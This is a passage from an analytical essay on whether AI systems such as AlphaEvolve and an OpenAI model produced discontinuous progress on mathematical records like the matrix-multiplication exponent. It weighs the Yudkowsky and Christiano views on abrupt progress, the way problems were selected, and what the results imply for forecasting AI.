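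The value for Gerbicz also shows an oddity of the method, which is that the second improvement on a neglected problem is likely to count as a discontinuity. AlphaEvolve's modest gain after 18 years without progress set a slow baseline, so a slightly larger gain two weeks later looks like a large jump.

Whether AlphaDev's sorting result was a discontinuity depends on what it is compared with. Its routine for sorting five items took 70% less time than LLVM's old code, which had been in place for over a decade. But it was hardly an advance over the sorting networks and vector instructions that programmers already knew.

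A record that has reached a known limit, such as the rank of 3×3 schemes mod 2, can't improve however good search methods become, so the lack of new records there is no evidence that the methods have stopped improving.

### Breadth

None of these calculations measures how many different problems a system can work on. That number grew from a handful of related operations for AlphaTensor to dozens of problems for AlphaEvolve. In October 2026, OpenAI published one general model's results on 372 problems.

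The work needed to set up each new problem fell at the same time, from designing a game and a network to writing a single prompt. This drop is stronger evidence of a sudden change in these four years than most of the records are, and it came mainly from the switch to language models already trained on a great deal of mathematics and code.

Nobody can express this change in breadth as years of progress, because there was no earlier trend to extrapolate. How to count problems is also arbitrary. Perminov improved 207 matrix formats in one paper with a random search, which could count as 207 problems or as one. The number of problems tried also overstates the number advanced. AlphaEvolve set records on about a fifth of its first 50 problems, and OpenAI's model produced publishable results on about 9% of the 4,000 it received.

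### Three readings of the record

AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated in 2021 whether AI progress will be abrupt. Yudkowsky expects that it will. *Will there be a discontinuity in AI capabilities?* describes one of his examples, the large gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans. Evolution produced that gap in little time, so a modest change in design can apparently make a very large difference to a mind's abilities.

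The 9/4 result fits this view well. Specialists had refined one method for 35 years and covered 3.3% of the distance. A different idea then covered the rest within weeks. By Amanov and colleagues' account, the proof contains new ideas but also relies on much older tools, including Schönhage's theorem of 1981 and a theory that Strassen published in 1988. Nobody had found a way to combine such tools, though someone could in principle have done so decades earlier. A general model with enough computing power found it first, as one would expect from Sutton's essay.

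Georgiev and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of AlphaEvolve. They think it mostly finds constructions that were already within reach. Simpler methods soon caught up with many of the records, which supports their view. For 5×5 matrices mod 2, Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima beat AlphaTensor after 14 months, starting from the usual method, so AlphaTensor was probably not much more than a year ahead of simpler search on that problem. The time simpler methods take to catch up measures how much difference a system made more directly than the pace of earlier records does. It is still a rough measure, because the later searchers knew that a better scheme existed and may have looked harder as a result.

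Nobody has matched the 9/4 result in this way. In less than a month, Pass replaced OpenAI's abstract argument with an explicit algorithm, but Pass generalised a step from OpenAI's proof, and simplifying a proof is much easier than finding one.

Christiano argues that if many people are trying to improve something and stand to gain from it, somebody will usually build a slightly worse version before anyone builds a very good one. Progress on the things people care about most therefore tends to be smooth, and jumps occur mainly where people had made little effort before.

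Most of the evidence here fits the view that gains were larger where people had done less work. AlphaDev's biggest gain was in long-neglected library code, and the 11 extra spheres came on a problem with two advances in about four decades. The gains were small where people had already worked hard, with a 1% cut in Gemini's training time and a 7.6% cut in the record time for the CIFAR-10 speed contest.

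The exponent is a difficult case for Christiano's argument, because it was one of the best-known open problems in theoretical computer science. But a famous problem doesn't necessarily have many people working on it, and Zadeh lists only seven improvements between 1990 and 2025, all refinements of the same method. Christiano's argument is also mainly about technologies with a market, and nobody could sell an algorithm that is useless in practice.

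This defence is only partly convincing. After any jump, someone can say that the successful approach had been neglected, since by definition others had not pursued it far enough. To test the argument, researchers would have to measure the effort put into many problems in advance, for example by counting papers or spending, and then see where the jumps come.

### Who picks the problems

Any count of jumps also depends on who chose the cases. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities, so it treats its results as a loose upper limit on how common discontinuities are. AlphaEvolve's developers picked the problems for its first test, and its later challengers chose from problems where it had just made progress.

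The exponent stands out partly because it was among the greatest successes from the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI's model tried. In AI Impacts' study, the average trend had about 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year. If open mathematical problems had the same rate, 4,000 of them would produce about four such discontinuities a year without AI. One large jump, chosen after the fact, is therefore weak evidence that AI makes jumps more common.

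The whole release is much stronger evidence. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI classed about 234 of the problems as fully solved. Solving a problem is not quite the same as a large discontinuity, and AI Impacts' rate comes from technology rather than mathematics, but these differences are too small to account for the gap between four and 234.

Success rates depend just as much on the choice of problems. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, five times the October rate. The model presumably had not become worse, so the October problems were probably harder. Outsiders cannot test the model on their own problems because OpenAI has not released it.

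### Was the 9/4 result itself sudden?

The bound fell suddenly, but the models' mathematical ability had been rising quickly for at least a year. Christiano and Yudkowsky had forecast whether an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that score in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but only by a factor of two, and both men had thought the result unlikely.

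Two months later, Rybin (2025), in *Using GPT-5 to prove new theorems on matrix multiplication*, asked how fast one can multiply a collection of matrices, and answered the question in a few days with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. This was a much easier problem than the exponent, because Rybin found no earlier work even on multiplying three matrices. By Christiano's argument, we should expect quick gains on neglected questions like this one.

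The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems whose answers a program can check. Its *AI in math* reports that by October 2025 models had solved 57% of them at least once. In January 2026 Epoch AI also introduced a test of unsolved problems that professional mathematicians had seriously tried to solve. The same month, the mathematician Daniel Litt argued that AI's mathematical abilities could stay uneven for a long time.

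The rise was somewhat uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares several explanations for models' scores on four measures. On three, the best explanation was that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a single jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Scores on the fourth did not accelerate. Epoch AI cautions that several other accelerating curves also fit each measure well, so the basic shape of the trend is uncertain.

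A smooth rise in ability can cause a sudden fall in a bound. Suppose that proving 9/4 requires an ability of 100 on some scale, and that successive models reach 80, 90 and 101. The first two leave the bound unchanged, and the third lowers it to 9/4. Across thousands of problems of different difficulty, the number solved would rise much more gradually. To find out whether the October result reflected a jump in ability, OpenAI would have to give the same 4,000 problems to each of its earlier models and publish how many each one solved.

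Whether progress looks discontinuous also depends on the time scale. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* gives the example of world economic output, which fits a single smooth curve over 10,000 years, although the industrial revolution seems sudden on the scale of millennia. Conversely, the exponent's jump on a scale of decades has visible stages on a scale of days. Maier dates OpenAI's bound of 2.258 to late September and the 9/4 proof to 2 October. At the pace since 1990, the first improvement would have taken about 960 years and the second a further 68, so most of the jump came before the 9/4 proof.

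OpenAI then published both on 6 October with hundreds of other results, which made progress look more abrupt than it was. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) describes excitement and alarm among mathematicians. Their surprise was understandable, but part of it came from seeing all the results on the same day.

The proofs also look less like a break with the past than the list of solved problems does. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the 372 groups of results, chosen for their prominence. Xie classes some of the techniques as new, but repeatedly found established methods used in new settings. None of the 38 groups contained a new theory on the scale of the major theories of modern mathematics.

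### What to expect of AI

AI Impacts cares about discontinuities because a sudden advance in AI would probably be harder to prepare for and more likely to shift power. The group writes in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that it has not seen a convincing argument that a large jump is more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are very rare, though it considers the question open.

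The jump in the bound on the exponent does not settle that question, because the model's own ability may not have jumped. But it is a reason to take less comfort from AI Impacts' view. Even if AI improves gradually, its effects on a particular field can be sudden, because the field may see little effect until a model is able to solve its main problems. The field's own records give no warning of this. The bound of August 2026 was almost exactly on the trend since 1990. Tests of the models' general ability in mathematics were a better guide.

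AI is unlikely to produce equally large jumps everywhere it is applied. In all the cases here, a program or a proof could show whether an answer was right. Even OpenAI's model, which needed no numerical score, produced proofs that others could check. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. Most decisions in business, politics or medicine have no such test, and people may wait years to learn whether a decision was good.

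Failure also does unusually little harm in mathematics. OpenAI could discard more than 3,600 unsuccessful attempts and publish the rest. A system that succeeded 9% of the time at running a power grid would be worthless, however good its successes. Records don't measure reliability, which matters more for such tasks than a model's best result.

The limits in these problems are facts about multiplication and sorting, so they give no reason to think that AI's abilities will level off in fields where nobody has proved a limit.
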